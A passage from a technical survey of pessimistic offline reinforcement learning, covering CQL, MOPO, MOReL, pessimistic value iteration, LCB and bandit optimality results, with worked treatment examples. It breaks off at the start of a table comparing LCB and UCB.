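The policy changes throughout training, so the usual version of CQL picks μ anew at each step, making it proportional to exp Q(s, a). This replaces the average under μ in the loss with log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum. The loss then pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current estimates, which are also the estimates that selection bias is most likely to have inflated. Kumar and colleagues, however, motivate the method by distribution shift.

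### What the lower bounds guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove two lower bounds for the value of a fixed policy. With only the downward push, every Q-value in the recorded states is at or below its true value if α is large enough. With both changes, and μ equal to the policy, only the policy's average value in each state has this guarantee, and individual Q-values can be too high. The weaker guarantee allows a smaller penalty. Since a policy's value is an average over its own actions, a bound on that average is enough to prevent an overestimate.

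Both results hold with high probability and rest on assumptions about sampling error. For each recorded pair, the backup that the algorithm computes from the data may differ from the true backup by at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of records of that pair. The penalty has to outweigh this error. For the simpler version, the condition is

α μ(a|s)/β(a|s) ≥ c/√n(s, a), for every state-action pair

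where c depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the required confidence. The α that guarantees a lower bound thus shrinks as data accumulate, in proportion to 1/√n if all counts grow together. Kumar and colleagues say so explicitly, and add that with unlimited data an extremely small α would do. But α is a single number for the whole dataset, so the pair that is hardest to cover sets it for all the others.

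The proofs also assume that the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability in every recorded state, which excludes the unsupported actions that motivated the method. If β is zero for some action and μ is not, the squared term in the loss vanishes for that action and only the term that lowers its Q-value remains, so a table entry would fall without limit. Kumar and colleagues suggest clamping Q-values to a fixed range if necessary. In a neural network, the values of similar actions also constrain the estimate, but its size then depends on how the network generalizes and not on the formula.

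Another theorem covers a policy that is still learning. It assumes that the policy changes slowly, because otherwise the policy could move to actions that CQL has not yet penalized. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a lower learning rate for the policy than for the Q-values in their experiments. They extend some of the bounds to linear models and to a simplified theory of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

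### Ratios and counts

The penalty in a lower confidence bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the CQL penalty contains no n. If the dataset grows and the doctors' habits stay the same, β does not change, so the penalty stays the same unless someone lowers α.

Suppose doctors give a treatment to 10% of patients and a new policy would give it to 90%. The ratio is 9, so the CQL penalty is 8α. The table compares this penalty with a count-based penalty of two standard errors, for a treatment with a 79% survival rate. All penalties are in percentage points.

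| Records of the treatment | Ratio penalty with α = 1 | Count penalty | α that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 26 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Going from 10 records to 10,000 divides the count penalty by √1,000, or about 32, and leaves the ratio penalty unchanged. The ratio penalty is too small to cover the sampling error with 10 records, and about ten times larger than necessary with 10,000.

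The excess affects the choice as well as the forecast. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximizing the CQL value is the same as maximizing the policy's value on the recorded data minus α times the distance between the policies, the sum of squares given above. Suppose the treatment that doctors give to 10% of patients saves 3 percentage points more than the usual one. If the new policy gives it to a share p of patients, the hospital maximizes

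3p − α (p − 0.1)²/0.09

With α = 1, the best p is 0.235, so the policy withholds the better treatment from more than three quarters of patients. The best p is the same with a thousand records or a million, as long as the observed difference stays at 3 points. With α = 0.1, the policy gives everyone the better treatment.

The ratio can also fail to reflect a shortage of data. If a hospital has treated a condition four times, using each of two treatments twice, β is one half for both. A policy that always chooses one of them has a ratio of 2 and a penalty of α, the same as it would with 2,000 records of each treatment.

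The ratio is easier to defend as a response to distribution shift, because it measures how far the new policy's actions depart from the recorded ones. Jiang and Xie's coverage measure is also a ratio of this kind. However, the error in an estimate depends on both the mismatch and the amount of data, and the theory for CQL accounts for the amount of data only through α.

Kumar and colleagues describe a count-based variant in an appendix, with a penalty of α(μ − β)/n(s, a) that vanishes as records accumulate. Because 1/n falls faster than the sampling error, α would have to grow with the count to preserve the lower bound. Kumar and colleagues used the ratio version in their experiments. On Atari games, they set α to 4 with 1% of the available data and to 1 with 10%, which is the direction the theory predicts.

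### The results for conservative Q-learning

The main tests used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots in which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL was roughly level with the best earlier methods on datasets from a single policy, and gained most on datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert data for Hopper, CQL scored 110.5, while the best of the other methods scored 11.1. Only CQL made real progress in the larger mazes that a simulated ant had to cross, though it scored about 15 in the hardest ones. On Atari with 1% of the data, it scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, against 384 for the next best method.

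For three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues also compared each method's estimated returns with the returns its policies earned. CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points too low, or 23 to 157 points too low without the upward push. A common alternative, taking the lowest estimate from several separately trained critics, overestimated returns by thousands of points or more even with 20 critics. BEAR overestimated them by about 4 to 1,400 points.

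These results made CQL a standard baseline, and researchers still try to reduce its pessimism. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replaced the one-step backup with one that uses longer stretches of the recorded trajectories. This brings the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's value, and Kim and Oh report less excessive pessimism and better D4RL scores than with one-step methods. Other methods, including implicit Q-learning, avoid evaluating unsupported actions during training.

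### Penalties on a learned model

In 2020, two groups concurrently applied pessimism to a model of the environment. A model-based method first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then trains a policy on simulated experience from the model. This simulated experience can include states that the dataset does not contain, but the policy can also learn to *exploit* the model by favouring states and actions for which the model's predictions are too favourable.

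Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that pair. If u really is such a bound and λ is large enough, the penalized value of any policy is at most its true value. It is also not far below. Let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that policy π meets in simulation. The model may overstate or understate the policy's value by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π), so the penalized value is at most 2λε(π) below the true one.

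The learned policy has the highest penalized value, which gives

true value of the learned policy ≥ true value of π − 2λε(π), for every policy π

Setting π to the best policy shows that regret is small if the model is accurate on the states and actions that policy visits, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere. But the theoretical λ can be very large. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and the discount factor is 0.95, λ is 19, so an error bound of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.95, almost as much as the largest possible reward.

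In practice nobody has a guaranteed error bound. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states, and used the widest predicted range as u. They left λ for the user to choose, and acknowledge that their uncertainty estimate lacks theoretical guarantees. The estimate also reflects noise in the environment rather than a shortage of data. A treatment with thousands of records but unpredictable results would get a large penalty, although its average effect is well known. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried only this estimator. Descriptions of the method now tend to use disagreement among the networks instead, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, because disagreement is a better sign of what a model has not learned.

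Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on tasks that required behavior not found in the data. In one, the data came from a simulated animal trained to run, and the new task rewarded jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded attempt scored 1,809, MOPO scored 4,017, and the same algorithm without a penalty scored 2,971. In another, an ant that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, and the version without a penalty scored 14. The methods that stay close to the recorded actions did not clearly improve on the best recorded attempt in either task. MOPO was weaker on some D4RL datasets from a single, partly trained policy, perhaps because their actions varied too little to train a good model.

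*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is guaranteed to be below a threshold, and unknown ones. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the simulated agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. In the theoretical version, this reward is the lowest that the environment allows, so an action without data is penalized as if it led to the worst possible future. The practical version trains four models and treats a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a chosen amount.

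A gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, as Yu and colleagues point out, whereas a policy that enters HALT cannot leave. Later methods have used both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to train real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated trajectories at unreliable pairs, much as MOReL does but without the negative reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens the MOPO penalty to the lower confidence bounds of pessimistic value iteration.

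The analysis of MOReL separates sampling error from missing data in a single formula. Part of its regret bound comes from the finite number of records and goes to zero as the dataset grows. Another part comes from gaps in the data. With unlimited records and perfect planning, the bound becomes

regret ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)] × average of γᵀ

where R is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is about 20R if this happens after 13 steps and 0.24R if it happens after 100. If the best policy never reaches an unknown pair, the bound is zero.

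Neither more records of the same kind nor a better algorithm can remove this loss. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which every offline method has a regret within a logarithmic factor of the bound. Pessimism limits the damage from missing data but cannot recover the missing information.

MOReL scored an average of 64 on 12 D4RL datasets, against 55 for CQL and 37 for MOPO. A version of MOReL without pessimism was often about as good as BCQ and BEAR at first, but on three of four robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. This would be expected if optimization was gradually exploiting errors in the model. With pessimism, the policies improved steadily, and their simulated value never rose far above their true value.

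### The reasons given for each method

All five papers present distribution shift as the main problem. They differ in how they describe the part that selection plays.

| Method | Main reason given | Role of selection |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | The new policy's actions do not match the data | A maximum turns errors into lasting overestimation |
| BEAR | Backups use actions outside the data | Maximizing can lead to actions with unreliable estimates |
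| CQL | Distribution shift causes overestimated values | Training the policy to maximize Q-values favours overrated actions |
| MOPO | The new policy visits states outside the data | The policy exploits errors in the model |
| MOReL | The new policy visits states and actions outside the data | The policy exploits errors in the model |

Selection appears in every row, but as the mechanism by which distribution shift causes harm. None of the five treats it as a separate reason for pessimism that would remain if the data covered every action equally well. Later in 2020, Buckman and colleagues reversed the emphasis by attributing the harm from overestimates to the optimizer's curse.

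## Proofs that pessimism works, 2020 to 2022

Most of the methods from 2018 to 2020 used neural networks, which made it hard to tell the network's errors from those caused by limited data. Buckman and colleagues analysed problems with a finite number of states and actions, where a table can store every value exactly. They found that the greedy choice can fail badly even in these problems.

### Why one overestimate is enough

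Their main result, the two-term limit on regret mentioned earlier, applies to any choice among options. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimate. Let x\* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the one with the highest estimate, so the regret is f(x\*) − f(x̂). For any option x, adding and subtracting estimates gives

f(x\*) − f(x̂) = [f(x\*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

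The middle bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option. Dropping the middle bracket, and picking the x that makes the first one smallest, gives

regret ≤ min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

A single good option can keep the first term small, but the second depends on every option. The two sides are equal in some cases. For example, suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, and both have an estimate of 1. If we break the tie by choosing the option worth 0, the regret is 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.

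Buckman and colleagues invoke both the optimizer's curse and the worst possible world, which enter this proof at different points. The last bracket of the identity is the disappointment that Smith and Winkler studied. If x is set to x\* and the estimates are unbiased, the first bracket averages zero, so expected regret is at most expected disappointment. In the earlier example of three options one standard error apart, expected regret was 0.32 and expected disappointment was 0.54. The worst case enters when the proof replaces the chosen option's overestimate with the largest overestimate of any option. This can make the bound much looser, because a very poor option can be greatly overestimated and still not be chosen.

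An example in the paper has 1,000 arms that pay either 0 or 1. The first arm pays 99% of the time, and the dataset contains 10,000 pulls of it. Each of the others pays 1% of the time and has a single recorded pull. The chance that at least one of those 999 pulls paid is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 99.996%. An arm whose only pull paid has an estimated payoff of 1, which is higher than the first arm's estimate of about 0.99. The greedy choice is therefore almost always an arm that pays 1% of the time, with a regret of 0.98.

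Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic problems resemble this example, because choosing a policy means choosing among an enormous number of options. With the 750 states and 25 treatments of the sepsis studies, the number of policies that assign one treatment to each state has more than a thousand digits. Most policies are poor and most are hard to evaluate from the data, so some poor ones will look excellent. This is an informal argument about selection. All these policies depend on the same 18,750 state-action estimates, so they share errors, which makes selection bias smaller than it would be if each policy's estimate were independent.

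### The guarantee and the best penalty

Suppose that u(π) limits the error in the estimated value of each policy π, and that with high probability these limits hold for all policies at once. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts αu(π) from each estimate, with α between 0 and 1. The estimate is then at most (1 + α)u(π) too low and at most (1 − α)u(π) too high. If V(π) is the true value of a policy and π\* is the best one, the bound becomes

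regret ≤ min over π of { V(π\*) − V(π) + (1 + α) u(π) } + (1 − α) × max over π of u(π)

When α = 0, the data must be informative about every policy. Setting α = 1 removes the second term, so the data need only be informative about one good policy.

The bound from Buckman and colleagues always gives the strongest guarantee at α = 1, although they write that the best α generally lies between these extremes. Raising α increases the first term in proportion to u(π) and lowers the second in proportion to the largest u, which is at least as big. In practice, a smaller α can give better results, because u describes the worst plausible errors and real errors are usually smaller.

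The two can differ greatly in the example with 1,000 arms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives u = 0.023 for the first arm at 95% confidence. For the other arms, u is 1, the largest error possible.

| α | Upper limit on regret | Arm chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | Almost always a poor one |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | The good one |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | The good one |
| 1 | 0.05 | The good one |

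A penalty of 2% of the full size is enough to correct the choice, but the guarantee is still vacuous at that point because its bound on regret is at least 1, and regret can never exceed 1.

Pessimism can also make it worthwhile to randomize. Suppose the dataset has two records of each of two actions, and a policy takes the first with probability p. One of the error bounds that Buckman and colleagues derive is proportional to √(p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2). This is 0.71 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.5 for one that chooses by coin toss, so if the two actions have equal estimated values, the pessimistic choice is to toss the coin. Randomizing wouldn't help someone who maximizes the posterior mean, because the expected value of a mixture is a weighted average of the two actions' expected values.

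### Penalties from counts and penalties from distance

Buckman and colleagues divide pessimistic algorithms into two families. *Uncertainty-aware* algorithms use a penalty like u, which shrinks as records accumulate. *Proximal* algorithms penalize a policy for departing from the behaviour policy. In each state, the proximal penalty is

α × TV / (1 − γ)²

where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. The proximal family includes close relatives of BCQ, BEAR and CQL. MOPO and MOReL belong to the uncertainty-aware family, although Buckman and colleagues consider disagreement among networks a poorly justified measure of uncertainty.

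The proximal penalty is a crude version of the uncertainty-based penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so that number is a valid bound on the error for every action. The bound is crude because it is the same however many records an action has. A new policy's uncertainty equals the behaviour policy's uncertainty plus an extra amount that comes from the actions on which the two policies differ. Using the crude bound in that extra amount gives the proximal penalty. The behaviour policy's own uncertainty is the same for every new policy, so it does not affect which one is chosen.

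Like the CQL penalty, the proximal penalty does not shrink as data accumulate, so a proximal algorithm may never find the best policy. In theory, the penalty can also be severe. Moving probability p from one action to another changes TV by at most p and can gain at most p/(1 − γ), while the penalty for leaving the behaviour policy is αp/(1 − γ)². If α is at least 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99, no departure is worthwhile and the algorithm imitates the behaviour policy.

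Buckman and colleagues tested the algorithm families on an 8 × 8 grid, using datasets of up to 200,000 steps from a policy that acted at random half the time. The results matched the theory. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did best and approached the optimal policy as the dataset grew. The greedy algorithm eventually approached it too, while the proximal algorithm improved on imitation but levelled off below the optimum.

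With neural networks, Buckman and colleagues could test only the proximal kind of pessimism, because they knew of no valid way to calculate u for a network. On four simplified Atari games, the proximal algorithm generally did well with both near-optimal and exploratory data. In one game, Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, although the greedy algorithm was close to optimal when the data were moderately random. They expected better uncertainty estimates to make proximal methods, including CQL, obsolete.

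### Pessimistic value iteration

An error limit for whole policies does not show how to build a pessimistic policy one decision at a time. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave an algorithm that does this, called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It applies to problems with H steps, no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. PEVI starts at the last step and works backwards, with the value V̂ after the end set to zero. At step h it does the following:

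1. *Estimate.* For every state and action, use the data to estimate the expected reward plus the expected V̂ of the next state.
2. *Measure uncertainty.* Calculate a penalty Γ(s, a) from the same data.
3. *Subtract.* Lower each estimate by its penalty.
4. *Clip.* Move any result outside the possible range, from 0 to H − h + 1, to the nearest end of that range. Call the result Q̂(s, a).
5. *Choose.* In each state, pick the action with the highest Q̂, and use that number as V̂ for the state.

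Algorithms that collect their own data often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration. PEVI reverses its sign.

The two-stage illness from the earlier example illustrates the steps. Suppose the penalty for an action with n records is 1/√n. The rare treatment has four records, all survivors, so its penalty is 50 percentage points. The other three actions have 10,000 records each, so their penalties are 1 point. In the late stage, the usual treatment scores 79 − 1 = 78 and the rare one 100 − 50 = 50, so V̂ is 78. In the early stage, waiting scores 78 − 1 = 77 and immediate treatment scores 90 − 1 = 89. PEVI therefore treats immediately, which is the best policy. The greedy algorithm waited and then gave the rare treatment, and did 30 points worse.

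Jin and colleagues call a penalty valid if, with high probability, the estimate in the first step of the procedure is within Γ of the truth for every state, every action and every step at once. For a valid penalty they prove that

regret ≤ 2 × expected sum of Γ along the path of the best policy

In the example, the best policy makes one decision with a penalty of 1 point, so the regret is at most 2 points. The 50-point penalty on the rare treatment does not affect this bound, because the best policy never uses that treatment. Jin and colleagues use the term "oracle property" for this kind of guarantee, which depends only on data about the best policy even though the algorithm is not given that policy.

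The proof compares each Q̂ with what it should have been. Let

ι(s, a) = true expected reward plus V̂ of the next state − Q̂(s, a)

A positive ι means that Q̂ is too low. Take the learned policy π̂ first. In each state, V̂ exceeds that policy's true value by −ι plus whatever the excess is at the next step. Adding this up from start to finish gives

estimated value of π̂ − true value of π̂ = − sum of ι along the path of π̂

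The same calculation along the path of the best policy π\* has an extra term, because PEVI may choose a different action there:

true value of π\* − estimated value of π̂ = sum of ι along the path of π\* + sum of [Q̂(s, π\*(s)) − Q̂(s, π̂(s))] along the path of π\*

Adding the two equations gives the regret as a sum of three parts, all of them expected values:

| Part | Formula | With a valid penalty |
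|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | − sum of ι along the path of π̂ | At most 0 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | sum of ι along the path of π\* | At most 2 × sum of Γ |
| Optimization error | sum of [Q̂(s, π\*(s)) − Q̂(s, π̂(s))] along the path of π\* | At most 0 |

The last column takes only a few lines to prove. Before the subtraction, each estimate is off by at most Γ in either direction. Afterward, it is never too high and at most 2Γ too low, so ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. Clipping preserves these bounds because the true value lies inside the possible range. Optimization error is never positive because π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂ in every state. Only intrinsic uncertainty can add to the regret. In a problem with one state and one step, the decomposition reduces to the identity behind Buckman and colleagues' bound, with x set to x\*.

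### What the penalty removes

The first equation in the proof shows that spurious correlation is the learned policy's estimated value minus its true value. This is Smith and Winkler's disappointment, extended to a sequence of decisions. Jin and colleagues chose the name because the policy and the errors depend on the same data, and they point out that in a bandit the difference would average zero if the policy were independent of the errors. On this reading, pessimism corrects for selection bias.

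Intrinsic uncertainty depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path. The best policy is determined by the problem alone, so selection from the data plays no part. Suppose that only four patients in the two-stage example had received immediate treatment, and all four survived. Immediate treatment would score 100 − 50 = 50, less than the 77 for waiting. PEVI would wait and then give the usual treatment, so 79% of patients would survive instead of 90%. The upper limit on regret would be 100 points, which is useless because regret can't exceed 100 points anyway.

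Spurious correlation measures disappointment rather than regret, so it is only partly right to say that pessimism removes selection bias and leaves poor coverage of the best policy as the remaining source of regret. Jin and colleagues illustrate spurious correlation with a bandit in which every arm has a true mean of 0 and normal noise with variance 1, so no choice can cause regret. With ten arms and 100 records per arm, spurious correlation averages 0.15 and optimization error averages −0.15, so they cancel. The proof ignores optimization error because it can only reduce regret.

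Selection causes regret when the arms differ in both quality and amount of data. Suppose the best arm has a mean of 0.5 and 100 records, and nine others each have a mean of 0 and one record. The greedy choice is wrong about 96% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces this to about 9%.

A more serious difficulty is that the spurious correlation term averages zero only if the estimates are unbiased, and an extrapolated estimate for an unsupported action may be biased. If a hospital decides in advance to use a treatment that never appears in its records, and a model predicts 95% survival when the true rate is 60%, the spurious correlation is 35 percentage points, even though nobody chose the treatment for its high estimate. The term therefore includes extrapolation error as well as selection bias, and a valid penalty removes both.

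A valid penalty also has to cover the error for every state and action simultaneously. This is partly because of selection. The learned policy's path depends on the data, so nobody can say beforehand which errors will matter, and the proof protects against all of them. That takes a larger penalty than correcting the average bias would. The best-looking of 25 equally good treatments appears, on average, about two standard errors better than it is. By contrast, if errors are normal, limits that hold with 95% probability for all 18,750 state-action pairs in the sepsis data have to be about 4.7 standard errors from the estimates. In the tabular setting, a valid penalty for a pair with no records has to cover the largest possible error.

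### Learning from similar actions

With a table, records of one action reveal nothing about another. Jin and colleagues also analyse *linear* problems, in which a list of d known features φ(s, a) describes each state-action pair, and both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those features. PEVI then makes its estimates by regression, and the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs

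I is the identity matrix. If every pair has its own feature, the penalty becomes β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of records of that pair.

When pairs share features, an action that never appears in the data can still have a small penalty. Suppose the dataset contains 100 records with features (1, 0, 0) and 100 with features (0, 1, 0). The penalty for each of these is β/√101, or about 0.10β. An action with features (0.7, 0.7, 0) has no records, but its penalty is also about 0.10β, because the regression can estimate the effects of both features from the other records. An action with features (0, 0, 1) has a penalty of β, ten times as much, because no record contains the third feature. This relies on the linear assumption, and the theorem guarantees nothing if that assumption is false.

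The multiplier β is a constant times dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded trajectories and ξ is the permitted probability of failure. β is this large partly because of selection. The next-step values V̂ come from the same data as the regression, so the error bound must hold for every set of values the algorithm might have produced. Jin and colleagues show that using separate data for each step removes this dependence and lowers the factor d to √d. Each step then has only K/H trajectories, so splitting helps mainly when there are more features than steps.

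The same formula has a Bayesian interpretation. Jin and colleagues note that the regression weights are also the posterior mean under a normal prior, if the next-step values are treated as fixed. The square root in the penalty is then the posterior standard deviation of the pair's value, so PEVI ranks actions by their posterior mean minus β posterior standard deviations. Posterior sampling would instead use a random draw from that distribution. In a one-step problem with a correct prior, choosing by the posterior mean already removes the expected disappointment. Subtracting β standard deviations also gives a guarantee that holds with high probability in each individual problem, including those that are unlikely under the prior.

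If the data cover the best policy's path well, the regret in a linear problem falls in proportion to 1/√K. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset for which the average ratio of the regret to the summed square roots along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. In the hard problems, only one decision matters. It leads to a permanently good or a permanently bad state, and the algorithm has to infer from limited data which of two actions is more likely to lead to the good one. PEVI is therefore *minimax optimal*, meaning that no algorithm has a smaller worst-case regret, up to factors of d, H and logarithms. Greedy and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal in some settings.

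### Data that cover only the best policy

Earlier theory usually assumed that the data covered every policy. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) assumed only that the data covered the best one. Their measure of coverage, C\*, is Jiang and Xie's largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state and action to how often that pair appears in the data, calculated for the best policy. In a bandit, C\* is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data. It is 1 if the data come from an expert who always picks the best arm, and 20 if the best arm makes up 5% of the records.

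The greedy choice can fail even when C\* is close to 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe an example in which the best arm always gives a reward of ½, while each of the others gives 1 with probability ¼ and otherwise 0. If there are ten other arms with one record each, the chance that at least one of those records shows a reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. When that happens, the greedy choice is one of those arms, however many records the best arm has.

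They also prove more generally that for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies at least 91% of the data and the greedy choice still has an expected regret of almost 0.3. This is a worst-case result, because the bandit may change with the dataset size so that the bad arms stay rare enough to remain misleading. In any single bandit where every arm keeps appearing in the data, the greedy choice would eventually be the best arm.

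The LCB rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues study subtracts

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2n(a)) )

from the average reward of each arm, where A is the number of arms, n(a) is the number of records of arm a, and δ sets the confidence level. With 11 arms and δ = 0.05, an arm with a single successful record scores 1 − 1.74 = −0.74. If the best arm has 1,000 records, it scores 0.5 − 0.055, or about 0.445, so LCB chooses it.

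The guarantee follows from the same argument as for PEVI. When all the limits hold, the regret is at most twice the penalty on the best arm. With N records in total, the best arm should have about N/C\* of them, and is very likely to have at least half that many. Substituting n = N/(2C\*) gives

regret ≤ 2 √( C\* log(2A/δ) / N )

With 10,000 records and the same 11 arms, the limit is 0.07 if half the records come from the best arm, 0.22 if 5% do, and 0.49 if 1% do.

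C\* measures distribution shift, or how far the data are from what the best policy would produce. But in this formula it appears only in the ratio N/C\*, which is roughly the number of records of the best arm. A dataset of 10,000 records with C\* = 20 has the same guarantee as 500 records that all come from the best arm. As long as the best arm is present in the data, distribution shift has the same effect as a smaller sample, and more data of the same kind will reduce that effect.

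### When imitation beats LCB

For bandits with C\* of at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the rate √(C\*/N) in the worst case, so LCB is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If C\* is below 2, more than half the data come from the best arm, so someone who knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the most common arm. This rule fails only if another arm happens to appear at least as often, which becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. At C\* = 1.5, the expected regret is at most 0.003 with 100 records and less than 10⁻²⁵ with 1,000.

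LCB cannot match this. If two arms are nearly equal in value, the difference between their penalties and the noise in their averages both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so there is still a fair chance that the noise reverses the choice as N grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a two-armed bandit with C\* = 1.5 in which the regret of LCB with a fixed penalty coefficient falls no faster than 1/N.

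A larger coefficient would help, because a very large penalty makes LCB pick the most common arm and a very small one makes it greedy. But the coefficient has to grow as a power of N to get an exponential rate at C\* = 1.5, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that LCB then falls short of the best rate at C\* = 6, so no single setting is optimal for both. The larger penalty has an advantage when C\* is below 2 because the behaviour policy's preferences are evidence about which arm is best, and a large penalty happens to use that evidence. Neither selection bias nor missing data explains this advantage.

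With more than one state, picking the most common action is no longer safe, because a dataset can have a low C\* overall and still contain mostly bad actions in a small share of states. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any C\* between 1 and 2, there is a problem in which this rule has a regret of at least C\* − 1 even with unlimited data, or at least 0.1 when C\* = 1.1.

In these problems, which have S states but still only one decision, LCB is minimax optimal for every C\*, up to logarithms. Its regret is on the order of

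√( S(C\* − 1)/N ) + S/N

The second term comes from states where the best action never appears in the data. With expert data, C\* is 1 and only this term remains, so LCB learns as fast as imitation does. This is because when the best action in a state is at least ten times as common as all the others together, its smaller penalty alone is usually enough to make LCB choose it, even if its reward is only slightly better.

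These results describe how regret changes with the amount of data, and the constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. The penalty is √(2000 log(2SA/δ)/n). With S = 750 states, A = 25 actions and δ = 0.05, it falls below 1, the full range of possible rewards, only for state-action pairs with more than about 27,000 records. The sepsis data had about 13 per pair on average. Penalties this large would outweigh any difference in rewards, so the algorithm would in effect pick the most common action in each state, and that rule can fail permanently.

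For problems with many steps and a discount factor γ, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine LCB with value iteration, much as PEVI does. When C\* is clearly above 1, the regret is at most on the order of √(SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵N)), up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for all algorithms has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵, so the upper bound requires 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as the lower bound, or 400 times as much when γ is 0.95. They attribute this gap to the form of the penalty and expect that a penalty based on the variance of the outcomes would remove it.

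The lower bound and LCB's guarantee also differ when C\* is only slightly above 1, as it would be if most of the data came from an expert. The lower bound then depends on C\* − 1, while the guarantee still depends on C\*. With one decision, the smaller penalty on a common action was enough for LCB to choose correctly. With several decisions, the estimated value of the next state also affects the comparison between actions and can outweigh the difference in penalties. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that LCB is optimal in this range too, and prove a version of it has the right dependence on C\* in a three-step example with two states at each step.

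## Standards under which pessimism is and is not optimal, 2021 to 2025

Jin and colleagues described pessimism as "optimal in the sense of information theory". *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenged that description by proving that, in a bandit with a fixed dataset, the greedy choice and even an optimistic rule also come close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. Both sets of theorems are correct, but they cover different sets of problems.

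### One formula for three rules

The bandit has k arms. Arm i has a true mean μᵢ between 0 and 1, and the dataset contains nᵢ noisy rewards from it. The noise is at most about as spread out as a normal distribution with variance 1. Xiao and colleagues study rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

average reward of arm i + α/√nᵢ

The coefficient α is fixed in advance. Setting it to zero gives the greedy choice, and a negative α gives LCB. A positive α gives the *upper confidence bound* (UCB), an optimistic rule that favours arms with few records. This rule looks hard to defend offline, where a program cannot explore.

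Let β = √(2 log(k/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within β/√nᵢ of the true mean. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a suitable δ, every α from −β to β gives

expected regret ≤ 12 √( log(k/δ) / n_min )

where n_min is the number of records of the least-sampled arm. They also prove that no rule of any kind can guarantee a regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. LCB, UCB and the greedy choice are therefore all minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor. The result still holds if α differs from arm to arm within the permitted range, so a rule could be optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others.

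### Why the worst case does not separate them

As in the proof of Buckman and colleagues' bound, regret is at most the amount by which the best arm's score is too low plus the amount by which the chosen arm's score is too high. Sampling error and the adjustment each contribute at most β/√n_min to either amount, so the total is at most 4β/√n_min, whether the adjustment raises or lowers the scores.

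For the lower bound, suppose that the least-sampled arm is either slightly better or slightly worse than all the others, by about 1/√n_min. Its few records are not enough to tell reliably which is true, so any rule will often choose wrongly in at least one of the two cases, however many records the other arms have.

The hospital example illustrates this. The usual treatment saves 79% of patients and has 10,000 records, while a rare treatment has four. LCB subtracts 1/√n from each treatment's survival rate, where n is its number of records, and UCB adds the same amount. The regrets below are in percentage points, averaged over the possible results for the four patients.

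| Rule | Rare treatment saves 60% | Rare treatment saves 95% |
|---|---|---|
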